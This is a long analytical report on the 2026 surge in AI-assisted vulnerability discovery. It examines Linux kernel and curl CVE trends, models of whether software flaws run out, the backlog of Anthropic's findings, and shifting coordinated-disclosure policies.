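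The kernel's trend over time is stronger evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters* reports figures from a slide by Greg Kroah-Hartman. During much of the 6.x series, each release fixed roughly 500 CVEs. The number passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with version 7.2. The kernel team adopted its generous rules for assigning CVE numbers in 2024, so they cannot explain a jump in 2026. Tom's Hardware attributes the jump mainly to people searching the code with AI tools, and some of the kernel's CVE records credit AI-assisted analysis, with confirmation by Intel's security staff.

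Not everything these tools produce is useful. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, looked at 648 changes submitted for version 7.3 and estimated that between a third and a half were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications prompted by AI. Under the kernel team's numbering rules, some minor fixes like these probably also add to the CVE count.

When a subscriber to the mailing list asked how organisations were coping with the July batch, Kroah-Hartman replied that the kernel "isn't 'special' here" and that all companies were having to re-evaluate (Greg KH, 2026, *432 Linux kernel CVEs*).

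### Whether discoveries had peaked by late 2026

Anscombe hoped for a peak in discovery, but Microsoft's monthly totals don't yet show one. The count fell by 30% in May and then rose again in June, even if one counts only Microsoft's own flaws.

WeLiveSecurity's series ends in July, but other counts kept rising. In early September, Tom's Hardware expected version 7.3 of the kernel to exceed 2,000 CVEs if the trend continued. By Epoch AI's count, new CVEs worldwide rose by 39% between August and October. Some of that increase may still come from paperwork and duplicates. OpenAI's October search is stronger evidence that more flaws are being found, because it did not depend on how flaws are numbered. The company looked for the same kind of flaw in the same program as in July and found far more.

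## Whether the supply of vulnerabilities can run out

OpenAI's two searches of the Linux kernel cover one program over three months, which is too little to show whether vulnerabilities in general are running out. Researchers were arguing about the supply of vulnerabilities long before AI could search code. Their dispute bears on two of Anscombe's premises, that AI can find nearly all vulnerabilities and that better models will find fewer and fewer additional ones.

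### Sparse or dense

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about security policy, raised the question in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2014). He argued that whether the US National Security Agency should report the vulnerabilities it finds or keep them for spying depends on how many exist. If vulnerabilities are sparse, every fix helps, because it may well remove one that an attacker knows or would soon have found. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so fixing the ones the Americans find will hardly hinder the Chinese.

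In his keynote at Black Hat USA that August, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, the security researcher Dan Geer (2014) asked whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Removing one flaw from six is a real improvement, but removing one from six thousand makes no detectable difference. Geer also wanted the US government to buy up the world's vulnerabilities and have them fixed, which would be pointless if they were dense.

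Schneier believed that vulnerabilities were plentiful, and that fixing them therefore achieved little, because people find and fix only a small percentage of the total. AI might raise that percentage. Removing one flaw out of six thousand achieves almost nothing, but removing five thousand would mean that an attacker searching at random needs about six times as long to find one of the remaining thousand.

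He added that some flaws are harder to find than others. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. A program could therefore have a few easy flaws that everybody finds and many hard ones that almost nobody does. A reader commenting on *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (Schneier, 2015) pointed out that the overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find matters as much as the total number. Repairs help if both groups always find the same flaws, even when flaws are dense, but not if the groups look in different places, even when flaws are sparse.

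Nobody can work out from theory alone how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) approaches the question partly through the halting problem, which no procedure can solve because none can decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Related results imply that no scanner can correctly determine whether every possible program is free of flaws. People can still prove that a particular program lacks a particular kind of flaw, but for most software they have to count the flaws they find and look for a trend.

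### Two studies that reached opposite answers

Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, looked for such a trend in 2004. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used a public US database of vulnerabilities and the release dates of the programs they affected. He reasoned that if searchers find a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month, their discoveries should decline along a curve:

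*discoveries per month = N × b × e^(−bt)*

Here *N* is the number of flaws at release, *b* is the share of remaining flaws found each month, and *t* is the number of months since release. With 100 flaws and a share of 5%, people would find about five in the first month and half as many per month after 14 months. One can calculate *N* from how steeply monthly discoveries decline. If they don't decline, the data give no sign that the flaws will run out.

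Rescorla examined four programs in detail, including Windows NT 4.0, with 111 known vulnerabilities, and Sun's Solaris 2.5.1, with 106. None showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. He then grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in any program, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a convincing decline. When he pooled all the data, he got a half-life of about two and a half years, the time it would take people to find half of the remaining flaws. He considered even this estimate too optimistic and could not rule out zero depletion. His data ended too early to include flaws that would be found years later in recently released programs.

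This led him to an uncomfortable conclusion about disclosure. Publishing a flaw causes some attacks, because many users install the patch late. Keeping quiet causes attacks only if a criminal finds the same flaw. In Rescorla's simplest model, publishing reduces the expected harm only if

*p × (private harm + public harm) > public harm*

where *p* is the probability that a criminal would otherwise find the flaw, private harm is what attackers do with it in secret, and public harm is what they do after it becomes known. If public harm is 100 and private harm is 10, *p* has to exceed 91%. With a very large stock of flaws, the chance that anyone would find that particular one again is close to zero, so the researcher who reports it does more harm than good.

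Rescorla acknowledged that his data were poor. The database did not record when a mistake entered the code, so he used the release date of the earliest version listed as affected. He also had no measure of how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter solved the dating problem by closely studying one system, OpenBSD. Its developers had long given security priority, and its complete history of code changes is public. Ozment and Schechter reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They started with version 2.3, from May 1998, and collected the vulnerabilities reported over the next seven and a half years. For each one, they went back through the code by hand to find when the mistake was introduced.

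The researchers counted 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87 (62%) were already in the code at the start of the study period. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rate fell from one report every 20 days at the beginning to one every 42 days at the end. They also estimated that 67.6% of the original flaws had been found, which implies a total of about 129, with about 42 still undiscovered.

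That is good evidence of depletion, though it was slow. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws. The 67.6% estimate is less certain than the fall in reports, because only one of the seven models Ozment and Schechter tried passed their tests. Like Rescorla, they couldn't measure how much effort people put into looking for flaws. If fewer people were examining the old code by 2005, reports would have fallen even if just as many flaws remained.

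Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested whether repairs become rarer as flaws run out. They examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's code and found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A rise or fall in repairs might therefore reflect staffing rather than the number of flaws left.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues, 2022), a much longer follow-up, traced 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities over 22 years and 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities over nine years. It concluded that the number of remaining flaws was falling in both programs, although developers were not necessarily writing safer code than before.

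AI models then searched the same two programs. In OpenBSD, Mythos found the 27-year-old bug mentioned earlier, which had been there for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied and ever since. That one bug doesn't refute their model, which predicted that dozens would remain. The Firefox results are harder to reconcile with the hope that vulnerabilities will run out. Between 2011 and 2020, people found about 180 vulnerabilities a year in Firefox, and by Shi and colleagues' measure few were left compared with earlier versions. Mythos then found 271 bugs for a single release. Some were in code newer than 2020, and Mozilla counted bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Even so, the earlier decline probably reflected the limits of the search methods as well as a shrinking supply.

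### Why each further flaw costs more

Fuzzing gives an early indication of what happens when a cheap automatic method of finding flaws spreads. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs to measure how adding computing power affects the discovery of flaws. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same flaws again. But each additional new flaw found in a fixed time might require twice as many machines as the one before, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of new flaws.

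This is because random inputs trigger some flaws far less often than others. Suppose a program has one flaw that a random input triggers once in 1,000 tries, another once in 10,000, another once in 100,000, and so on. A fuzzer that tests 1,000 inputs a second needs about a second to find the first flaw, ten seconds for the second, nearly three hours for the fifth, and 28 hours for the sixth. Ten machines would find the sixth in under three hours but need 28 hours for the seventh, so ten times the computing power finds only one more flaw in the same time.

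Böhme and Falk's general formula gives each flaw *i* a probability *pᵢ* that a random input triggers it. After *n* inputs, the expected number of flaws found is

*S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]*

Common flaws enter this sum almost at once and rare ones very late. The exponential growth in the number of machines needed depends on how rarity is distributed among the flaws, and it would not occur if all flaws were equally hard to find. Böhme and Falk estimated what large fleets of machines would find by recording ordinary runs and rescaling the time, assuming that a thousand machines achieve in an hour what one achieves in a thousand hours. Real machines lose some time coordinating, so the number needed would be higher.

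This result is partly encouraging for Anscombe's argument. A defender doesn't have to remove every flaw if the next one is too expensive for attackers to find. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million, and finds five critical ones. After Google fixes those, the program would still have flaws, but an attacker running the same fuzzer on 5 million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug within a month.

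The protection lasts only while the attacker uses the same fuzzer. A language model doesn't have to hit a flaw by chance, because it can read the code and find a value like the photo viewer's four-byte marker. A new method changes all the probabilities in the formula, and some of the rarest flaws become easy to find.

Repeated runs of one unchanged model probably follow a similar curve. Each run has some chance of finding a given flaw, so early runs find the obvious ones and later runs mostly find them again. OpenAI's two kernel searches, however, used different models. If the fuzzing result carried over, the larger October budget should have yielded only modestly more flaws, but with a newer model the number of flaws found grew faster than the cost.

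Flaw counts since fuzzing spread are consistent with this. By the time of Böhme and Falk's paper, Google's fuzzers had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects. On many of those projects, the fuzzers had stopped finding new bugs. When Böhme and Falk started from the test files that the projects had built up, the fuzzers almost immediately stopped reaching anything new, and the researchers had to delete the files to have something to measure. Yet the yearly count of recorded vulnerabilities across all software rose from 1,307 in Rescorla's database in 2002 to 48,175 in the CVE catalogue in 2025. Much of that growth came from new software and changes in how vulnerabilities are counted, so it doesn't show that fuzzing failed. Fuzzing probably used up many of the flaws it could find in well-tested projects, but it left many logic flaws, like those that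 NOVA later found.

### Estimating the total from overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and counting how many marked fish are in a second catch. The same method, which was used for the rough estimates for the Arizona State kernel search, works for vulnerabilities if two searchers examine the same version of a program.

Suppose one searcher finds 300 flaws and another finds 200, with 60 in common. The second searcher has found 60 of the first one's 300, or 20%. If that searcher finds 20% of all flaws, the 200 must be a fifth of the total:

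*300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000*

With only 6 flaws in common, the estimate is 300 × 200 / 6 = 10,000. The two searchers have together found 440 different flaws in the first case and 494 in the second, but that is 44% of the estimated total in the first case and only about 5% in the second.

The calculation assumes that a flaw found in one search is no more likely to turn up in the other. People doubted this from the start. In a mailing-list exchange about Rescorla's paper, one objection was that experienced auditors think alike and so find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the conclusion did not follow, but acknowledged that nobody had studied independent rediscovery enough.

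The objection is stronger for AI models, because the searchers may be copies of one model or different models with similar training. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. Two models always find the same 100 easy ones, and each model has a one-in-ten chance of finding each of the other 900. Each model then finds about 190 flaws. They share the 100 easy ones and, by chance, about 9 hard ones. The formula gives 190 × 190 / 109, or about 331, which is about a third of the true number. If neither model can recognise a certain kind of flaw, the estimate leaves that kind out.

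The formula can also overestimate the total. If two teams divide a program between them, they will find almost none of the same vulnerabilities, and the formula will produce a huge number. The same happens if nobody notices that two differently worded reports describe one vulnerability.

The many duplicate reports about the Linux kernel are therefore weak evidence that it has few vulnerabilities left. Duplicates would be much stronger evidence if they came from very different methods, such as fuzzing, language models and human expert review.

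### curl as a test case

The best public record for testing depletion comes from curl, a program and software library for transferring data over the internet. It has an estimated thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and games consoles. After every confirmed vulnerability, project leader Daniel Stenberg searches the code's history for the change that introduced it. *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (Stenberg, 2024) reported 161 CVEs in curl by December 2024. The median flaw had been in the code for about seven years (2,583 days) before it was fixed, and the oldest for nearly 25 years (9,039 days).

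In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) proposed using these dates to test whether tools are close to finding everything. If they are, the only vulnerabilities left should be ones that developers have just added, so the age of newly found flaws should fall towards zero. The number of bug fixes should also drop, because fewer bugs would be left. At the end of April 2026, neither figure had started to fall, and he concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs. He called a single project a very weak basis for statistics.

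His graph would also be slow to show a change, because it plots the average and median age of all the vulnerabilities ever fixed in curl, which numbered 188 by then. Even if the latest 20 had all been brand new, the median would have moved only ten places down a list of the other 168 ranked by age. A graph of the ages of each month's finds would show a change much sooner.

Age can mislead in another way too. If curl's developers caught every new mistake before release, all later discoveries would be old flaws, and their age would keep rising as the stock of flaws shrank. Age therefore has to be read together with the number of finds.

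The 2026 entries in curl's official list of flaws include one that could send a user's login details to the wrong server. It dates back to version 7.10.6, released in 2003. Another dates back to version 7.62.0, from 2018. Two cases are too few to tell us much about the average age of flaws, but they show that searchers were still finding old ones.

The number of vulnerabilities found rose. The table combines the figures in Stenberg's release notes and newsletters; the June number is the difference between his running totals.

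| curl release in 2026 | Days since the previous release | Vulnerabilities in curl |
|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 (April) | 49 | 8 |
| 8.21.0 (June) | 56 | 18 |
| 8.22.0 (September) | 70 | 9 |
| 8.23.0 (October) | 42 | 24 |
| Next release (planned for 9 December) | 56 | 18 by 14 November |

Curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July, Stenberg recounts, so some of the summer's finds were probably reported in time for the October release instead of September's. That delay could have made it look in September as if the peak had passed. Together, the two releases fixed 33 flaws in 112 days, about two a week, which is close to the rate for June. In the first month after the October release, the project confirmed 18 more, about four a week.

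In his newsletter of 9 October, Stenberg called the 24 vulnerabilities a record for one release cycle, even though the cycle was two weeks shorter than usual. A week later he reported that the team had resumed work on its inbox after a short break for the release and already had five more. The October batch included a flaw that the curl project rated "high", a grade it had given only twice since 2021. An attacker could use the flaw to run code on a victim's machine, but only after a long series of unlucky coincidences.

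In April, Stenberg thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By mid-November he had counted 81 confirmed ones, half as many as in the project's history through 2024.

His other measure, the rate of bug fixes, had not fallen by then either. The April release contained 282 fixes, nearly six a day, and the September release contained 302, just over four a day. In a little more than three weeks that autumn, the developers merged over 200, about nine a day. Some of the autumn increase is due to people working faster after a summer break, and the rate depends on how many bugs the team can handle as well as how many exist.

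### The November scan of curl

At the end of October, curl joined OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic searches important open-source projects at intervals. On 5 November the scanner delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdict on the 45:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
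| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified real mistakes three weeks after a release that had fixed 24 vulnerabilities, so curl had clearly not run out of *bugs*.

The result for *vulnerabilities* is more encouraging. The scanner rated one finding as medium severity and the rest as low. The maintainers accepted five, all of which they rated low. They confirmed 11% of the scanner's claims, compared with 15% or 16% of the reports they received in the spring. The scanner may have reported trivial problems because few serious ones that it could find were left.

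But curl had just raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have received a CVE a year earlier. The scanner may also classify too many findings as vulnerabilities, which is Stenberg's interpretation. One scan cannot establish a trend. Later scans of curl by the same service would be better evidence if the model and the maintainers' standard stayed the same.

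A scan can find few vulnerabilities even when many remain. When Mythos first searched curl in the spring, it found only one vulnerability, of low severity. People took this as a sign of how thoroughly others had already examined the code. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) credited decades of careful work but insisted that curl still had security problems. After curl's June release alone, the project published or prepared fixes for 51 more vulnerabilities. Developers may have introduced a few of them after the Mythos scan, but the typical curl flaw is years old, so most were probably already there.

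Anthropic later reported the high-severity flaw that curl fixed in October, according to Stenberg. He doesn't say which model or harness found it. If the flaw was already in the code in the spring, Anthropic's first scan missed the most serious curl vulnerability in three years.

### Running out for one model, or for good

"Running out" can mean two things. A program is *depleted relative to a model* when that model, with a given harness and budget, finds almost nothing more in it. It is *depleted outright* when hardly any vulnerabilities remain for anyone to find. A scan that finds nothing is evidence only of the first kind of depletion.

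Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and model A can recognise 200 of them. Once the developers have fixed those 200, further scans with A find nothing, although 800 flaws remain. Model B can recognise 600 of the original flaws, including all of A's, so it finds 400 more. Model C can recognise 700, including all of B's, and finds another 100. The fall from 400 to 100 would be encouraging, because C found fewer new flaws than B despite being better at finding them. But 300 flaws would remain, and a model that works in a new way might find most of them.

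Premise 5 is a prediction about this sequence, in which each new model scans code after the software's makers have fixed the vulnerabilities that earlier models found. Repeated scans with one model cannot test it.

The public evidence so far doesn't show such a decline. In the kernel, OpenAI's newer model found many more flaws than its predecessor. In curl, other people using other tools found dozens of vulnerabilities after one of the strongest models had found only one. Neither comparison is clean, because harnesses and budgets also changed, and the kernel's developers had not yet fixed all the flaws found in earlier searches.

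Aisle's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* predicts that the pattern will continue. The company, which uses AI to look for flaws, argues that every improvement in models exposes a new set of flaws that had been out of reach, and notes that years of fuzzing never found all the flaws in OpenSSL. Aisle has a commercial interest in there being more to find, but the experience with fuzzing supports its argument. Fuzzers reached a plateau on many programs, and language models then found flaws that the fuzzers had missed. Aisle accepts that the total is finite, so its argument is about how long the supply will last.

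Stenberg has mentioned a suggestion that AI discovery will level off within a few years, as fuzzing did, and says he will have to wait and see. Such a plateau would help defenders, because an attacker limited to the same models would find little in a program that its makers had already searched and repaired. But the makers would have to search again whenever a better model appeared, and they would not know how many more flaws it would find.

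Researchers could test whether a program's vulnerabilities are running out by freezing one version, except for fixes, and giving each new model the same budget to search it. If two or three successive models each found fewer serious flaws than the last, and a very different method, such as an expert audit, also found few, the results would solidly support Anscombe's first and fifth premises for that program. OpenBSD would be a good program to test because its vulnerability reports had already halved by 2005.

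## Reporting and disclosure when discoveries outpace maintainers

A flaw stays in a program until someone reports it to the maintainers and they fix it. The Arizona State team found kernel flaws faster than it could report them. It could presumably have sent the kernel's developers a list of a thousand suspicious places in an afternoon, but that list would have been nearly useless to them.

### Why a report costs more than a find

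The kernel's reporting guide, which the developer Willy Tarreau revised in November 2026, sets a high standard for reports. According to *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), reporters must name the exact versions affected, describe the problem and its impact, identify what triggers it, and include a reproducer, which is a file or short program that makes the flaw appear. The developers won't process a report that gives the version only as "latest mainline", the newest code at the time. People who used AI must also test the reproducer and any patch they propose. If the tool can't produce a working reproducer, the developers have good reason to doubt that the flaw is real.

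So in the photo viewer example, once the researcher has found the line that copies the caption, she still has to find out which releases contain it and check that her photograph crashes the version people use. To judge the severity, she also has to know whether a stranger can get such a photograph onto someone's screen.

Most of the remaining work falls on the maintainers. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl's seven-person security team handles a report. Several members usually examine the claim, test the reproducer and question the reporter, which takes between hours and several days. If they accept the report, they agree on a severity with the reporter and draft a patch. In slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg still estimated hours to days per report and added that the fix is usually quick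 once the team has confirmed the flaw. A tool that wrote every patch instantly would therefore save the team only a small part of the work.

The slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, security engineers would need 1,780 hours to review them, which Contrast priced at $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan. Contrast has a commercial interest in making raw AI scans look wasteful, and a second model can discard findings it cannot reproduce, so engineers don't have to review them all by hand. But half an hour per finding is less than curl's maintainers need for a typical report.

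The Arizona State team had the same problem. If each of the roughly 1,000 kernel flaws it found took four hours to write up properly, one person would need about two years of full-time work. The kernel's developers would then need time to deal with the reports.

### curl's accurate reports

Until early 2026, curl's main problem was worthless reports. One report shown in Stenberg's slides named a function that did not exist and described a crash that never happened, with invented output from a debugging tool. The project had been paying bounties for real flaws, which gave people a reason to submit even doubtful reports. It stopped paying on 1 February and left HackerOne, the website where it received reports, but returned to the site in March.

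After that, the invented flaws practically disappeared, according to Stenberg's April post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of earlier years. About 15% or 16% described real vulnerabilities. Over the year, another 43% or so described ordinary bugs. At those rates, the team finds one vulnerability and about three ordinary bugs in every six or seven reports.

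Accurate reports take longer to handle than worthless ones. A maintainer can close a report within minutes if it refers to a function that does not exist. If a report correctly describes strange behaviour under an unlikely combination of settings, the team has to work out whether any real program uses that combination. Stenberg (2026) complains in *ignore the slop* that reports now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves. He credits AI with making it easy to produce good reproducers, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job. But AI models, like many human reporters, are still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, so the maintainers have to decide which it is.

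Curl received about ten new reports a day over an October weekend and the days after it, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October. He spent most of that week sorting, fixing and dismissing them. A year earlier, the team had been getting three or four reports a week. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that all of curl's key maintainers were overloaded and that the project had to act to survive.

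Many people advise him to ignore reports written with AI. He replies that this would leave users exposed to real flaws, and that some of curl's maintainers sell support contracts that include secure releases. Rejecting every minor vulnerability wouldn't work either, because the CVE system has an appeals process. If curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, another organisation will. The team can still refuse claims about flaws that would never hurt a user.

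Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Python, Firefox and git, told Stenberg in April that they saw the same trend. They were responding to an informal poll on social media, which cannot show how common the problem is, but their projects include some of the most widely used open-source software.

### Duplicates on the kernel's security list

Many people run similar models on the same code, so maintainers receive repeated reports of the same flaw. Linus Torvalds complained in May that duplicates had made the kernel's private security list almost unmanageable. Secrecy makes this worse because researchers who write to a private list cannot see what others have already reported. Maintainers then have to recognise that differently worded reports describe the same flaw, and answer each one.

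In the abstract for his July keynote to networking developers, *LLMs and the kernel security process* (2026), Kroah-Hartman wrote that their part of the kernel was taking the brunt of a flood of "security" reports (his quotation marks). According to the kernel's guide, most reports that reach the private list concern ordinary bugs, because the senders don't know which kinds of attacks the kernel is supposed to withstand. Tom's Hardware reported that by September, maintainers were describing themselves as "completely overwhelmed".

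A small batch of reports from Microsoft did much better. Its FORGE Lab used an AI system codenamed MDASH to look for bugs in the kernel and sent the developers 59 reports. By 11 November these had led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs, according to Zhang (2026) in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*. The lab also demonstrated eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. If each fix resolved one report, the developers fixed 64% of the reported bugs, and at least five of the fixes had no CVE.

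Zhang's post is about how hard it is to turn AI findings into validated vulnerabilities and accepted fixes. Much of the high share of fixes is probably due to work the lab did before it contacted anyone, which Microsoft can afford. Preparing thousands of reports the same way would be much harder.

### What became of Anthropic's findings

Anthropic's vulnerability searches have produced thousands of findings. The company publishes running totals and a ledger that tracks individual findings. The table combines figures for 2 November from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

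| Anthropic's findings on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by its models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reviewed candidates confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Ledger: duplicates | 1,654 |
| Ledger: withdrawn | 419 |
| Ledger: not yet sent to maintainers | 193 |
| Ledger: sent, but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
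| Ledger: marked as fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed 217 of the roughly 5,100 flaws that Anthropic had sent them, or about 4%. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity instead compared the fixes with the nearly 38,000 findings and called the result a "staggering failure". That comparison is unfair, because more than 31,000 of the findings were unreviewed candidates, and maintainers generally cannot fix flaws they have not heard about.

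Even 4% is probably too low. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, in large batches, and Garrity had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, or about 12%. Press reports in May gave 75 fixes for 530 serious flaws, or about 14%. The number of fixes has therefore risen a great deal since the spring, but there is no sign that a larger share of flaws is being fixed.

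Some of the shortfall may be because many entries are new, since the ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between early September and early November. But it gained only 15 fixes in that time, and maintainers had already had reports of some of the serious flaws for more than 90 days.

Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to well over 1,600 in the same period. Garrity had warned that the longer findings wait, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix them first. That wastes Anthropic's effort, but users still benefit from the fix.

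He also questions Anthropic's statement that 94.2% of reviewed candidates were real, because the ledger contains so many duplicates and withdrawals. Duplicates don't contradict that figure, since a flaw that two people report is still real. A better reason to question it is that, on the dashboard, the number of reviewed candidates rose by 1,368 between 26 August and 2 November, while the number confirmed as real rose by 1,433. Anthropic must have changed some earlier verdicts or its way of counting.

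By the same figures, people were reviewing about 20 candidates a day while the models were adding more than 200. At that pace, the existing backlog would take over four years to review even if the models stopped searching. Anthropic acknowledged in October, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

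Anthropic's answer was OSS Scanner, the service that curl joined. It sends findings to maintainers without human review, and Poireault reports that Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. Garrity objects that this moves triage from a rich company to the open-source maintainers it promised to help. But the service is voluntary, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes it as meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

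curl managed its first batch reasonably well. Stenberg fed the 45 claims to his team over several days to soften the impact, and within two weeks the maintainers had assessed all of them and dealt with 30 of the 41 real bugs. He thinks that other people with AI models would otherwise have found and reported the same problems separately. A second batch of 25, all of low severity, arrived at the start of December, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 5 December. The team put it off until after the release planned for 9 December. Stenberg has said that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain trivial.

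### More openness and shorter embargoes

Coordinated disclosure depends on an embargo, an agreed period during which nobody publishes the flaw. The embargo works well if the maintainer can fix the flaw before anyone else finds it, which is less likely when many people have similar AI models.

Shoshitaishvili's team considered the arrangement already broken because disclosure can put users like the hospital in more danger. AI makes it more likely that a criminal would find the flaw anyway, which favours publishing under Rescorla's rule, but it may also help attackers use a published flaw sooner, which favours silence. The rule alone therefore cannot determine whether to publish, and projects have been trying different compromises.

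Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker and has kept only high and critical ones private. More than 90% of the reports it received in recent years fell below "high". A maintainer labels each new report as awaiting assessment, and anyone can comment on whether it is a vulnerability and how serious it is. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that the team will reconsider a verdict if somebody makes a convincing case.

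Stenberg doesn't expect handling reports in public to reduce the work each one takes, but he hopes more people will share that work. Whenever curl published a set of fixes, researchers immediately gave them to AI models to look for omissions and similar mistakes. If the fixes are public earlier, they can find the problems before the release. Organisations that distribute curl can also prepare their updates sooner. Reporters can now see what others have sent, which should prevent some duplicates.

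The main objection is that attackers can read the tracker too. Stenberg admits that the policy gives them somewhat longer to exploit flaws, which puts users at risk, and he sees no way to avoid it. Some people also fear that a reporter will mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it. Stenberg considers this unlikely because reporters almost never understate a problem. An attacker might still combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which severity ratings for single flaws can miss.

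Stenberg wrote that the new system had received more than 50 reports by 14 November. It was still too early to tell whether openness had reduced the maintainers' work.

Secrecy can still be useful when a flaw is serious. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), published a week before curl's October release, warned users that the release would fix a high-severity flaw and that the team had moved the date forward because of it. Stenberg withheld the details until the fix was ready, so administrators could plan an urgent update without the warning showing attackers where the flaw was.

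The kernel's developers divide public from private information differently. Under their revised guide, a person who finds a bug with AI sends the fix and a description through the public patch process, but sends the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers. The developers argue that several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day, so "keeping it private would protect nobody". Handling the fix in public saves time and lets other researchers see that somebody is already working on it. But a public patch can show an attacker where to look, even if its description leaves out how to exploit the flaw. The private security list remains for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit and threaten many users.

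Anthropic is keeping embargoes but shortening them. According to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), software makers will have 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws, and 45 days to fix the rest, for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. If a maintainer does not reply, the company will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch appears, down from 45. The new limits do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.

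Anthropic says the 90-day period assumed repairs at human speed and little chance that anyone else would find the same bug. Its own searches now produce more rediscoveries, and models can help write the fixes. Both points are reasonable, but the time maintainers need to assess a report has not fallen in the same way. A project that can handle one serious flaw a week could have about 13 reports open at once under a 90-day limit and still finish each on time, but only four under a 30-day limit. Anthropic recognises the extra pressure and promises to agree on a sustainable pace before sending many findings to one project. It also allows more time for flaws that are hard to repair quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

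On 20 and 21 October, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to the products' makers, sent details of six serious Linux flaws to public mailing lists as well as to the maintainers. No one had yet prepared a fix. Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, does not explain why the details went to public lists, but it was most likely an accident.

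Five of the flaws were in the kernel and one was in ConnMan, a separate program that manages network connections. One kernel flaw came with a working exploit that let an ordinary user take full control of several common versions of Linux. Another let an attacker on the network, without logging in, crash a machine running the kernel's file-sharing server or read some of its memory. For a third, only the report's title became public.

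On 24 October the security company Sysdig knew of no attacks, but several of the flaws still had no fix in any released kernel. AlmaLinux, one of the affected systems, had patched versions in testing by 23 October but had not yet released them to ordinary users. Four days without known attacks is weak evidence that such leaks are harmless. The delay in patching supports keeping serious flaws private, since attackers had a working exploit as soon as the flaws were public, before users could get a patch.

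### Gold Eagle and other help for maintainers

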